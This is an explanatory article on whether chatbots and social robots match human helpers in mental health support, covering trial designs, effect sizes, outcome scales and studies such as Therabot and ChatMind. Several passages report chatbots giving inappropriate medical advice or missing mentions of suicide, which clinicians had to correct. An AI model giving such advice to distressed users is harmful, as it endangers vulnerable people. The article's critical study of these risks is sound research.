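# Do robots and chatbots deliver mental health and well-being support as well as people do?

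## What is being compared when a machine and a person deliver psychological support?

Psychological support ranges from treatment for disorders such as depression to coaching for people who are well and want to cope better. Until recently it nearly always came from another person, such as a licensed therapist, trainee, peer counsellor or coach. Chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech, now offer some of the same help. So do social robots, physical machines that help people by talking, gesturing or responding to touch. Here, "automated coach" means either a chatbot or a social robot, and "human helper" means the person it is compared with.

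Much of the interest in these machines comes from a shortage of mental health workers. The World Health Organization, in *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025), put the global median at 13 per 100,000 people. In the United States, the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, in *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), found that 137 million people, 40% of the population, lived in areas officially short of mental health professionals. The shortage is only part of the reason people go without treatment, though. Of the roughly 29.5 million US adults who had a mental illness and went untreated in 2024, only about 6.1 million felt an unmet need for treatment.

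One in ten US adults already uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share among Americans aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2%, about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot, so some use chatbots in addition to care.

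Someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist needs to know whether a chatbot is better than nothing. A health service considering replacing therapists with chatbots needs to know whether its patients would be worse off. These questions require different trials, and readers can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the other.

### The machines and their jobs

Scripted chatbots, also called rule-based chatbots, came first. According to Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, they use decision trees, fixed answer options, and matching on keywords or on the likely intent of a message. If someone types that they slept badly, the program detects the word, follows the branch for sleep and sends a reply that a person wrote in advance. It cannot send an unforeseen reply, but it answers poorly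 when a message fits no branch. Woebot, the best known scripted chatbot, started in 2017 and closed in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026) links the closure to regulatory uncertainty and a growing preference for systems that write their own text.

Those newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. An LLM chatbot can respond to whatever the user mentions, but it can also produce bad advice that nobody has vetted, so developers add checks. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, told an LLM in two or three sentences to act as a therapist using a particular exercise. They used a second prompt to ask the model whether each drafted reply was problematic, and the program filtered out the replies it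 flagged. We can learn little from a trial of a chatbot set up for therapy about general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, which McBain and colleagues gave as examples in their survey.

Robots add embodiment, a physical body in the room. Some look like animals. Paro, a furry robotic baby harp seal that weighs six pounds, has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture. It accounts for eight of the twelve adult studies that Scoglio, Reilly and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Use of Social Robots in Mental Health and Well-Being Research*. The Haptic Creature, about the size of a large cat, lies on the user's lap, breathes and purrs. Neither can hold a conversation, but humanoid robots can. NAO, just under two feet tall, talks, gestures and walks, and the Pepper robot appears in several coaching studies. As with chatbots, their lines may come from a script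 or an LLM.

In *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation*, Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues (2007) defined socially assistive robotics as help through social rather than physical interaction, and they wanted the robots to add to therapists' work without replacing anyone. The robot Paro doesn't fit that definition neatly, because people are meant to hold and stroke it.

A teleoperated robot is a special case because a person elsewhere controls what it says and does. In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing*, Bodala, Churamani and Gunes (2020) seated an experienced mindfulness coach in another room in front of a camera. Software estimated the position of his head and upper body and moved the robot Pepper to match. He saw the participants through the robot's camera on a virtual reality headset, and they heard him from a speaker hidden behind the robot. If participants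 in such a study respond as well as they would to the coach himself, that suggests the robot's body is an adequate substitute for his, but it leaves open whether software could run the session.

The jobs vary, as do the machines. A machine may provide all of the support or do one task within a larger treatment. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (Axelsson, Churamani and colleagues, 2022), the robot Pepper conducted a half-hour session alone, using a script that a psychologist had helped to revise. Guided internet CBT is an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy with regular written feedback on the patient's exercises, which takes a therapist about 20 minutes per patient per week. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), an LLM wrote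 the feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every message before it was sent and changed none of them.

Robots can also play a supporting role. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* (2026) concerns a robot that encourages people to keep up with an online course that has no therapist. In care homes, staff use the robot Paro as a tool in sessions they lead with residents, sometimes following a manual.

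The job a study tested matters a good deal. A model whose messages a psychologist reviews could match human feedback writers and still be a poor choice to leave alone with a patient in crisis.

### Coaching for the well and treatment for the ill

Axelsson and colleagues make the usual distinction between therapy, which manages mental illness, and coaching, which aims to raise well-being, optimism and the pursuit of goals in people who are not ill. This distinction determines who can take part in a study. They turned away volunteers who were taking medication or having treatment for their mental health, and used questionnaires to check that nobody had high anxiety or depression. Hlynsson and colleagues instead required participants to score high enough on a social anxiety scale to suggest a disorder, but excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide.

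If healthy students like a robot, that doesn't show it can treat a mental health problem. Healthy volunteers also have little room to improve on a symptom questionnaire, so it is hard to tell a good coach from a useless one. Clinical trials are limited in a different way, because they often exclude the people in most danger.

Three kinds of exercise recur in the studies. One is CBT, which starts from the idea that unhelpful thoughts and learned habits keep distress going. For example, a student who is sure that everyone will notice her voice shaking might write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, then speak up in a seminar and compare what happened with what she predicted. Patients do much of this as homework between sessions, usually on worksheets. Kian and colleagues point out that a worksheet has the same fixed questions whatever the patient writes, while a therapist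 follows up on the answers. They wanted to see whether an LLM could provide some of that follow-up.

In mindfulness training, people practise paying attention to the present moment, often to the breath, and bringing their mind back without self-reproach when it wanders. The course studied by Bodala and colleagues had five weekly sessions of about 40 minutes, each with some teaching, a guided meditation and conversation with the coach.

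Positive psychology exercises direct people's attention to what is going well. The robot Pepper asked people for two events that had affected them, two things they were grateful for and two accomplishments. It asked for these first from recent weeks, then from the present, and then had people imagine them for the weeks ahead.

A good part of all this is instruction and prompting, which a script can carry. Responding to what the person says back is harder.

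### What the comparison group can show

Psychological distress rises and falls on its own, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst, so many would improve without support. Trials therefore need a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what a trial can show.

People in a waitlist control get the treatment only after the trial ends. People in usual care get whatever they would ordinarily receive, which may be a lot or almost nothing. People in an active control get a credible alternative, such as a self-help book, or a plush toy in place of a robot seal. Only a comparison with a human helper directly tests whether a machine does as well as a person.

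Suppose, with invented numbers, that over eight weeks people on a waitlist improve by 2 points on a depression questionnaire, chatbot users by 5 and a therapist's patients by 8. A trial with only the first two groups would show that the chatbot works, because its users improved by 3 points more than the waitlist group. The result would be the same if the therapist's patients had improved by 5 points, or by 3, so a waitlist trial can't show whether a chatbot works as well as a therapist. Two of the prominent recent trials of AI chatbots used waitlist or information-only controls, according to *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026).

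Even when a trial includes a human helper, it matters who that person was and how much time the patients got. Ten of the 13 people who wrote feedback for Hlynsson and colleagues were psychology students in their last term of clinical training, and the other three were licensed psychologists. Cavalera and colleagues describe a trial in which one group had daily access to a chatbot and the other had three hour-long therapy sessions a week. Any difference between those groups could come from the kind of helper, the amount of help, or both.

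Expectations also complicate the comparison, because participants normally know whether they are talking to a machine. Hlynsson and colleagues cite drug research in which patients who took an antidepressant but believed it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking. In their own trial, they therefore varied the true source of the feedback independently of what patients were told about it. Some who received AI feedback were told that a human had written it, and some who received human feedback were told that it came from an AI. All had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.

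### Effect sizes, and what "equally good" requires

Studies use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If chatbot users finish with an average symptom score of 10 and the waitlist group with 14, and the standard deviation is 8, then d = 4/8 = 0.5. When scores follow a bell curve, this means the average chatbot user is better off than about 69% of the waitlist group. A closely related measure, g, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Some papers report improvement as a negative number because symptoms went down. An effect size means little without its comparison group, because a 0.5 advantage over a therapist would be far more impressive than the same advantage over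 a waitlist.

The most common mistake in this literature is to read "no significant difference" as "equally good". A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two treatments had the same effect, and in a small trial even large differences can arise by chance. Bodala and colleagues had nine people in each group. With groups that small, the observed difference must be at least about one standard deviation to be significant on the usual test. Even if a machine were much worse than a person, a study of this size would probably not detect it.

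In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin before seeing the data, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then test whether they can rule out anything worse. Suppose the margin is 3 points on a symptom scale, and a positive difference means the chatbot's patients end up worse. The trial yields a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the interval runs from −1 to 2, the chatbot could be anywhere from 1 point better to 2 points worse. That is within the margin, so the trial has shown non-inferiority. If the interval runs from −1 to 5, the difference is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the chatbot could still be 5 points worse. The trial has then shown neither that the chatbot is good enough nor that it is worse.

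Hlynsson and colleagues set a margin of 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points on their scale. Their interval ran from −3.62 to 5.91, past the margin at both ends, so the result was inconclusive. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, which left them only a 50–60% chance of passing their own test.

The margin of 0.30 is debatable because it is wider than a conventional small effect. If a human treatment beat no treatment by only 0.2, a substitute with no effect could still pass.

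A chatbot can also pass, even with a narrow interval such as −1 to 2, when neither its patients nor the therapist's benefited. This can happen if hardly anyone in the trial does the exercises, or if the participants were barely distressed to begin with, so both groups finish level. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if one exists. The best protection is a third group that gets no treatment or a weaker one. If the therapist's patients do clearly better than this group, the trial was able to detect a real effect.

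Hlynsson and colleagues had two control groups, a waitlist and a self-help group that worked through the same nine modules without feedback. Treatment did much better than the waitlist (d = −1.23), so the trial could detect the effect of the course as a whole. But the AI and human groups took the same course and differed only in who wrote the weekly comments. The self-help group matters most for comparing them, because if written feedback adds little to the modules, it makes little difference who writes it.

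## Which outcomes do the studies measure, and what can each one show?

Most trials of automated coaches rely on questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. They cover symptoms, well-being, mood, and opinions of the helper. Only the symptom questionnaires give direct evidence of whether someone with a disorder is recovering, and even then a change in score may be too small for the person to notice.

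### Symptom questionnaires

The studies repeatedly use three questionnaires: the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN) for social anxiety. On each, people rate a list of problems, and a higher total means worse symptoms. The problems include taking little pleasure in things on the PHQ-9, trouble relaxing on the GAD-7 and avoiding speeches on the SPIN. PHQ-9 and GAD-7 ratings run from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) and usually cover the past two weeks. SPIN ratings run from 0 to 4 and cover the past week.

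| Scale | Items | Range | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 9 | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 7 | 0–21 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| SPIN (social anxiety) | 17 | 0–68 | a cut-off between 19 and 24 suggests social anxiety disorder |
| WHO-5 (well-being) | 5 | 0–100 | higher is better; below 50 suggests poor well-being |
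| Warwick-Edinburgh (well-being) | 14 | 14–70 | higher is better |
| PANAS (mood) | 20 | 10–50, twice | separate scores for positive and negative mood |

The cut-offs are rough. Oladejo, Ajele and Idemudia (2026), in *Psychometric performance of the social phobia inventory (SPIN)*, pooled 41 studies and estimated that the SPIN correctly classifies about 80% of people with social anxiety disorder and about 80% of those without it. The cut-offs are still useful for judging how much a treatment achieved. In the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, participants started at about 40 on the SPIN, and those who received feedback finished at about 26. That is a large improvement, but the average participant was still above the usual cut-off.

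*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) uses two British trials with 1,122 depressed patients to estimate how big a change patients notice. At each follow-up, patients said whether they felt better than last time. The researchers estimated the change in score at which a patient had an even chance of saying yes. On average it was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it depended heavily on how ill patients were to begin with. The most severely ill needed a drop of up to 14 points on the PHQ-9 or 10 on the GAD-7.

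The common rule of thumb, 3 to 4 points on the GAD-7, is only approximate. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough*, followed 400 British primary care patients and estimated a threshold of 1.5 points for people with moderate symptoms. They also concluded that people with mild symptoms are unlikely to notice a benefit if a treatment has the same effect on everyone. This is a problem for studies of coaching, which mostly recruit people with few symptoms.

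In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the rule to interpret a trial with 90 young adults in China. GAD-7 scores fell by 1.94 points among people who had sessions with a chatbot and by 3.57 among those who had them with trained undergraduates, so only the second group came near a change that a typical person would notice. The rule works for one person's change over time and shouldn't be applied to the gap between two groups, here about 1.6 points, because a small average gap can mean that everyone did slightly better or that a few people did much better.

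### Well-being and mood

Coaching studies with healthy volunteers tend to use other scales. On the WHO-5, people rate five positive statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt calm and relaxed. According to *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a change of 10 points out of 100 is clinically relevant. The Warwick-Edinburgh scale has 14 positive statements about optimism, clear thinking and similar topics. Ryff's scales cover six aspects of a good life, including purpose, personal growth and self-acceptance. These aspects tend to change slowly, so a few weeks of coaching may have little effect on them.

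PANAS lists 20 mood words, ten pleasant and ten unpleasant, and people rate how strongly each applies. Researchers choose the period the ratings cover, which can be as short as "right now". PANAS is therefore suitable for detecting the effect of a single conversation, but a better mood after a conversation does not show that someone has recovered from a mental health problem.

Chatbots can also affect symptoms and well-being differently. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarised 14 reviews, one of which pooled 15 chatbot trials with young people. The effect on depression was moderate (g = 0.61), while the effects on well-being (0.04) and positive mood (0.01) were close to zero. A good result on one kind of scale therefore doesn't establish a good result on another.

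### Ratings by observers

Some people, including many young autistic children and people with advanced dementia, can't fill in a questionnaire reliably, so someone else has to rate them. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a trained examiner takes a person through set activities and conversations and scores their social behaviour. The ADOS is a diagnostic tool and is poorly suited to tracking change over a few weeks.

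*Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) reviews 27 randomised trials, nine of them with autistic children. In several of the nine, researchers used the ADOS, a diagnostic assessment for autism, only to describe the children they had recruited. They measured success by the child's behaviour during the session, such as how much the child spoke or looked at the robot. A child who talks more to a robot for six minutes may not talk more at school. A Dutch trial tested this better, though with only six boys. The researchers counted the questions each boy asked a human assessor before the training and again two weeks after it.

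Dementia studies often use the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, for which a carer reports how often and how severely symptoms such as agitation, apathy and delusions occur. Carers usually know which residents spent time with a robot, and they may hope that it worked. Robinson and colleagues found that only eight of the 27 robot trials reported using assessors who did not know which treatment each participant had received.

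### Alliance, credibility, satisfaction and engagement

Many studies measure things that might lead to recovery instead of recovery itself. The best established is therapeutic alliance, the bond between patient and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. Hlynsson and colleagues measured it each week with six short statements. They summarise earlier research in which a rise in a patient's alliance rating predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, even after researchers accounted for improvement also raising the rating. There is some evidence of a similar link with machines. Users of a cancer-support app with a scripted chatbot were less distressed later if they had felt that the app shared their goals and suited the task.

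Alliance is therefore a reasonable clue to who will improve within a treatment, but two treatments with equal alliance scores may not work equally well. Robinson and colleagues point out that people sometimes give quite high alliance ratings to self-guided online programmes, which have no helper. In one trial covered by *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025), the chatbot scored higher on alliance than an e-book, but that is very little evidence of how the chatbot would compare with a therapist.

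Credibility is how sensible a treatment seems to the patient, and expectancy is how much the patient thinks it will help. Both predict who finishes treatment and who improves, in face-to-face therapy and online. Before Hlynsson and colleagues assigned anyone to a group, 349 applicants rated the planned course twice, imagining feedback first from a human therapist or an AI, and then from the other. The human version averaged 35 points and the AI version 30, and 74% rated the human version higher. Yet the researchers detected no difference in symptoms at the end between people told to expect human feedback and people told to expect AI feedback. The estimate was imprecise, so expectations may still have had some effect.

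Satisfaction is weaker evidence. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, the undergraduates' clients scored about 64 out of 75 on a scale of perceived benefit, and the chatbot's users about 54. In the main analysis, however, neither group ended up significantly less anxious than people who had received nothing. Enjoyment is weaker evidence still. Robinson and colleagues describe a trial in which Dutch children with diabetes played educational quizzes with a robot. Children whose robot knew their name and favourite activity enjoyed the sessions more, and more of them chose to play again, but they learned no more about diabetes than children with an impersonal robot. The two groups had only nine and eight children, so the trial could have missed a difference in learning.

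Engagement means how often or how long people use a treatment. One of the reviews that Tieu and colleagues summarise found larger effects among people who used chatbots for longer. This is hard to interpret, because people who feel that a chatbot is helping have a reason to keep using it. More engagement also isn't always better, since heavy use of a chatbot can be a sign of overreliance.

Finally, some studies ask experts to read transcripts and rate the helper's skill. These ratings show whether the helper did what a good therapist would do. Studies of human therapists have found only a weak link between such ratings and how much patients improve.

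### Traps in comparing a machine with a person

Knowing whether their helper was a person or an AI may affect people's answers. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which people rated human-written replies to mental health problems more highly once they knew who had written them, while their ratings of AI replies hardly changed. Researchers can hide the source, but doing so may make the human help worse. Huang and colleagues told everyone that their helper was an AI, and in interviews none of the undergraduates' clients voiced any suspicion. Some of them found the replies a little mechanical, probably because the undergraduates were imitating a chatbot. The trial may therefore have compared the chatbot with people who were helping slightly less well than they normally would.

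Concealing the source doesn't always work, either. At the end of the Swedish trial, participants guessed the source of their feedback on a scale from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those who had received human feedback and been told so averaged only 58.

The timing of measurements also limits what the studies can show. In the review of chatbots for young people, three of the 15 trials lasted 20 minutes or less. A questionnaire about the past two weeks can't sensibly measure the effect of a 20-minute conversation, and a mood scale completed right afterward can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Only six of the 27 robot trials included any follow-up after the sessions ended, and the longest was 12 weeks. Tieu and colleagues report that the largest trial-based review in their set, with 32 studies, found short-term benefits from chatbots but no statistically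 significant long-term ones. CBT is supposed to teach skills that patients go on using, so the limited evidence on long-term effects is a serious gap.

Even a few dropouts can change a result. Huang and colleagues lost three of their 90 participants. When they kept everyone in the analysis and assumed the three had stayed at their last recorded score, the undergraduates' clients were not significantly less anxious than the untreated group (p = 0.091). When they left the three out, the difference was significant (p = 0.009).

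In the Swedish trial, only 96 of the 176 people who received feedback completed the final SPIN. In the main analysis, which also used the weekly scores of people who left, the AI group was 1.15 points behind the human group. Among those who completed the final questionnaire, the gap was 3.12 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dropout was higher in the self-help group, where only 20 of 44 people gave final scores. If the people who leave one group are doing worse than those who leave the other, comparing only those who remain is not fair.

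Some of the improvement in these studies would have happened without any support. In one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, the scores of patients who said they felt "about the same" had still dropped by about one point on the PHQ-9 and 0.6 points on the GAD-7 at the first follow-up. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, sleep and confidence about exercising improved over the four weeks, but no more with either helper than without one. Researchers can't subtract a standard amount to correct for this, because the amount varies. The Swedish waitlist group, for example, barely changed in nine weeks.

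All 27 robot trials reported at least one positive result, but in most of them the robot also made no difference, or did worse than the alternative, on some measures. A trial that measures ten outcomes has ten chances of a favourable result, so it matters which outcome the researchers named in advance as the main one.

### Harms that nobody asked about

Psychological treatment can also leave people worse off. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, cite estimates that 5–10% of patients deteriorate during treatment, though not necessarily because of it. Average scores don't show these patients, and symptom scales miss other kinds of harm, such as shame about being in therapy.

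Rozental and colleagues developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire to find such harms. It lists 32 possible effects in six groups: symptoms, poor quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure. For each effect, patients say whether it happened, how badly it affected them on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether the treatment or something else probably caused it. Among 653 people in Sweden, 38% reported that unpleasant memories had resurfaced, 37% reported more anxiety, and about 11% thought they had become dependent on their treatment. These figures may be too high for patients in general, because 464 of the participants had responded to media coverage about the negative effects of therapy.

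Good treatment can also have negative effects. CBT for social anxiety has people do the things they fear, and nearly half of those who answered a 20-item version of the questionnaire in the Swedish trial reported more anxiety. People who received AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, compared with 3.7 for people who received human feedback. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.6 fewer effects with AI to 2 more. Hlynsson and colleagues' abstract describes the AI feedback as working "without greater harm", which is a stronger claim than that interval supports.

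The questionnaire also has no items on some of the ways a chatbot can fail, such as giving false information or missing a mention of suicide, and a patient may not know that the advice was wrong. Rozental and colleagues dropped four items about internet treatment, including one about the user interface, because answers to them were only weakly related to answers to the other items. The alternatives are not much better. *Assessing the unwanted* (2019) found nine instruments for measuring the negative effects of therapy, and the evidence behind them was largely insufficient.

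Most trials don't look for harm systematically. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots that write their own replies. Only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. The review included only studies that gave some information about safety, so safety monitoring is probably worse in the wider literature. In one of the two, a trial of a chatbot called Therabot, clinicians supervised the replies and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Without that supervision, those problems would probably have gone unrecorded.

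Many studies of older and simpler programmes also leave out adverse events. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions…* (2026) covers 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. In the 2025 review of CBT chatbots, no study attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot, but many of the studies did not report on adverse events.

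Trials of human therapists often report harms poorly too. Rozental and colleagues cite a review in which only a fifth of psychological treatment trials mentioned harm. In *A Systematic Review of Factors Associated With Treatment Engagement and Outcome* (2025), which covers individual CBT for women during pregnancy and after birth, 13 of the 19 studies did not say whether any adverse events had occurred. So even a chatbot trial that counts harms carefully will often have no reliable figure for human therapists to compare with its own.

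## Do chatbots relieve depression and anxiety at all?

After a few weeks, people who use a chatbot are usually slightly less depressed than people who get no help. The evidence that chatbots relieve anxiety is weaker. Chatbots tend to hold people's attention longer than other self-help, such as a workbook or an ordinary online course, but they don't tend to make people feel any better than those do.

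### Scripted chatbots

In the best known early trial, from 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked 70 American college students with symptoms of depression or anxiety to spend two weeks either chatting with Woebot, which taught CBT techniques, or reading an e-book. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, the Woebot group ended up less depressed than the e-book group (d = 0.44) but no less anxious. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used scores from only 56 of the students. With so few people, the true effect on depression could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

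Later trials of scripted chatbots had mixed results. A Polish team tested a chatbot called Fido with 81 young adults, and depression and anxiety both fell. The comparison group read a book, but Yuan and colleagues found a difference of only 0.29 between the two groups' depression scores, with a confidence interval that included zero. Among 192 American women who had recently given birth, those who used a version of Woebot for six weeks improved more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than those who received usual care. They did no better on the GAD-7, which measures anxiety, or on the Edinburgh scale, which measures postnatal depression.

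The largest trial that Yuan and colleagues included had 487 people in Malawi. After eight weeks, chatbot users were barely less depressed than people on a waitlist (d = 0.07). One of the biggest effects in the 2025 review of CBT chatbots was on insomnia. South Korean adults with insomnia improved by more than one standard deviation on an insomnia scale after six weeks with a chatbot, but their depression and anxiety did not improve significantly.

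### Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot that runs on an LLM. Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing it in 2019 and trained it on material they based on established methods of psychotherapy, mainly CBT. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults through adverts on Meta's social networks. All had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to talk to it, and for another four weeks they could use it without prompts.

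In the first four weeks, participants sent the chatbot an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. By the eighth week, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with anxiety. In people at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%.

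Those percentages describe the Therabot group alone. Dartmouth's announcement gives the size of the waitlist group but not how much that group improved. The effect sizes are more informative because they compare the two groups. The 2025 review of CBT chatbots reports them as 0.85 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for eating concerns. All three are large, and well above what most other chatbot trials have found. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gave the trial an "excellent" evidence rating. The trial is good evidence that Therabot reduces symptoms more than being on a waitlist does.

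Headlines that Therabot matched human therapy rest on a comparison with results from other studies with different patients. In Dartmouth's announcement, Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy" from outpatient providers, but the trial assigned nobody to a therapist.

This comparison is risky because the two groups might have improved by different amounts without treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who answer an online advert would improve by 30% in eight weeks with no help, while patients who reach a clinic after years of depression would improve by 5%. If the first group uses a chatbot, the second sees a therapist, and both improve by 50%, the chatbot has added 20 percentage points and the therapist 45. Therabot's users had volunteered to talk to an AI, and almost three quarters of them were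 not on medication or in any other treatment, so they may well have differed from a typical therapist's patients. Comparing effect sizes instead of percentages helps only if the therapy trials also used a waitlist.

Therabot's users rated their alliance, or bond, with it at 3.59 on average. Heinz and colleagues describe this as comparable to outpatient psychotherapy, but that comparison is also weak because it uses ratings from elsewhere.

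The trial also didn't test Therabot on its own, because staff corrected bad replies and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Heinz himself said that no AI of this kind was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. He and his colleagues called for trials against an active control and against the same amount of in-person therapy.

### Against ChatGPT, online courses and workbooks

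A chatbot could beat a waitlist even if its therapeutic content has no effect, because almost any structured activity may help a little. Three recent trials tested this by giving the comparison group something to do.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an LLM chatbot for therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. ChatMind follows solution-focused therapy, in which the helper asks what the person wants to change and looks for a small next step. The researchers enrolled 185 adults, partly through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and analysed data from 147. None were in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, one group was meant to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, and another nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering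 them.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44) than in the questionnaire-only group. Neither chatbot significantly affected anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

Even the PHQ-9 result is fragile. After correction for the eight planned tests, ChatMind's advantage over no treatment had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers used one-sided tests, which detect only an effect in the expected direction, and the more common two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value. Many people also dropped out, either 37% or 52% depending on which of the paper's two counts is used.

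ChatMind and ChatGPT had almost the same results on the PHQ-9 (d = 0.03 in ChatMind's favour). But the confidence interval runs from 0.46 in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT, so either could be moderately better. In an earlier trial with 148 Chinese students, a CBT chatbot called XiaoE reduced depression more than a general chatbot or an e-book did. The general chatbot was probably much less capable than ChatGPT, which may explain the different result.

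*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Japanese trial with a neater design. It randomly assigned 1,187 adults to an online CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waitlist. Each week the first two groups watched a 15-minute video and filled in a worksheet for examining an upsetting thought. In the AI version, an animated character responded to people's entries with sympathy or advice on improving them. In the other version, people got neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". Participants did not know which version they had.

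Three months after the course ended, PHQ-9 depression scores were lower than in the waitlist group by 0.47 points among people who took the course with AI and by 0.62 points among those who took it without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the AI version was no better than the version without AI. The AI software was trained on 28,718 earlier worksheets and seems to predate LLMs, so a newer system might do better.

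In an earlier trial with 60 people per group, the plain course beat a waitlist by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 here. Small trials often exaggerate effects, but the gap may also be partly because most participants here had mild symptoms and because only about half of those offered the course did an exercise even in the first week.

The AI feedback did keep more people doing the exercises. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of the AI group were still doing them, compared with about 30% of the other group. So and colleagues attribute much of this to the sympathetic replies, because people who received one in the first week were far more likely to continue. But people had to do an exercise to get a reply, so this may largely show that people who start the exercises tend to continue.

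Their abstract also highlights a benefit among people who completed at least three sessions. Three months after the course, fewer of these AI users than waitlist participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. This is weak evidence for the AI because it compares the more diligent course users with everyone on the waitlist.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, found the same split between use and benefit with an LLM. They tested a chatbot app developed by their company, Limbic. For six weeks, they gave 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores who were not in therapy either the app or a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. They paid participants to fill in weekly surveys, but not to use the materials.

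App users opened the app 9.6 times on average and spent 61 minutes on it. The workbook group opened theirs 3.9 times and spent 16 minutes, although a tenth of them had printed it, and the researchers could not track reading on paper. Yet depression scores (PHQ-9) fell by 2.7 points in both groups. Anxiety scores (GAD-7) fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, a difference that was not significant.

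McFadyen and colleagues originally planned this as a non-inferiority trial but analysed it as a test of whether the app was better. They then added a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. The data favoured "no difference" by about six to one for both anxiety and depression.

Without an untreated group, it is hard to tell how much of this was natural recovery. Sixteen minutes with a workbook seems unlikely to account for a drop of almost three points. McFadyen and colleagues reply that waitlist groups in other trials usually improve less than this, and that people who used their materials for longer improved faster. The first argument relies on comparing people across trials, as the claims about Therabot did, and for the second it is unclear whether the use or the improvement came first.

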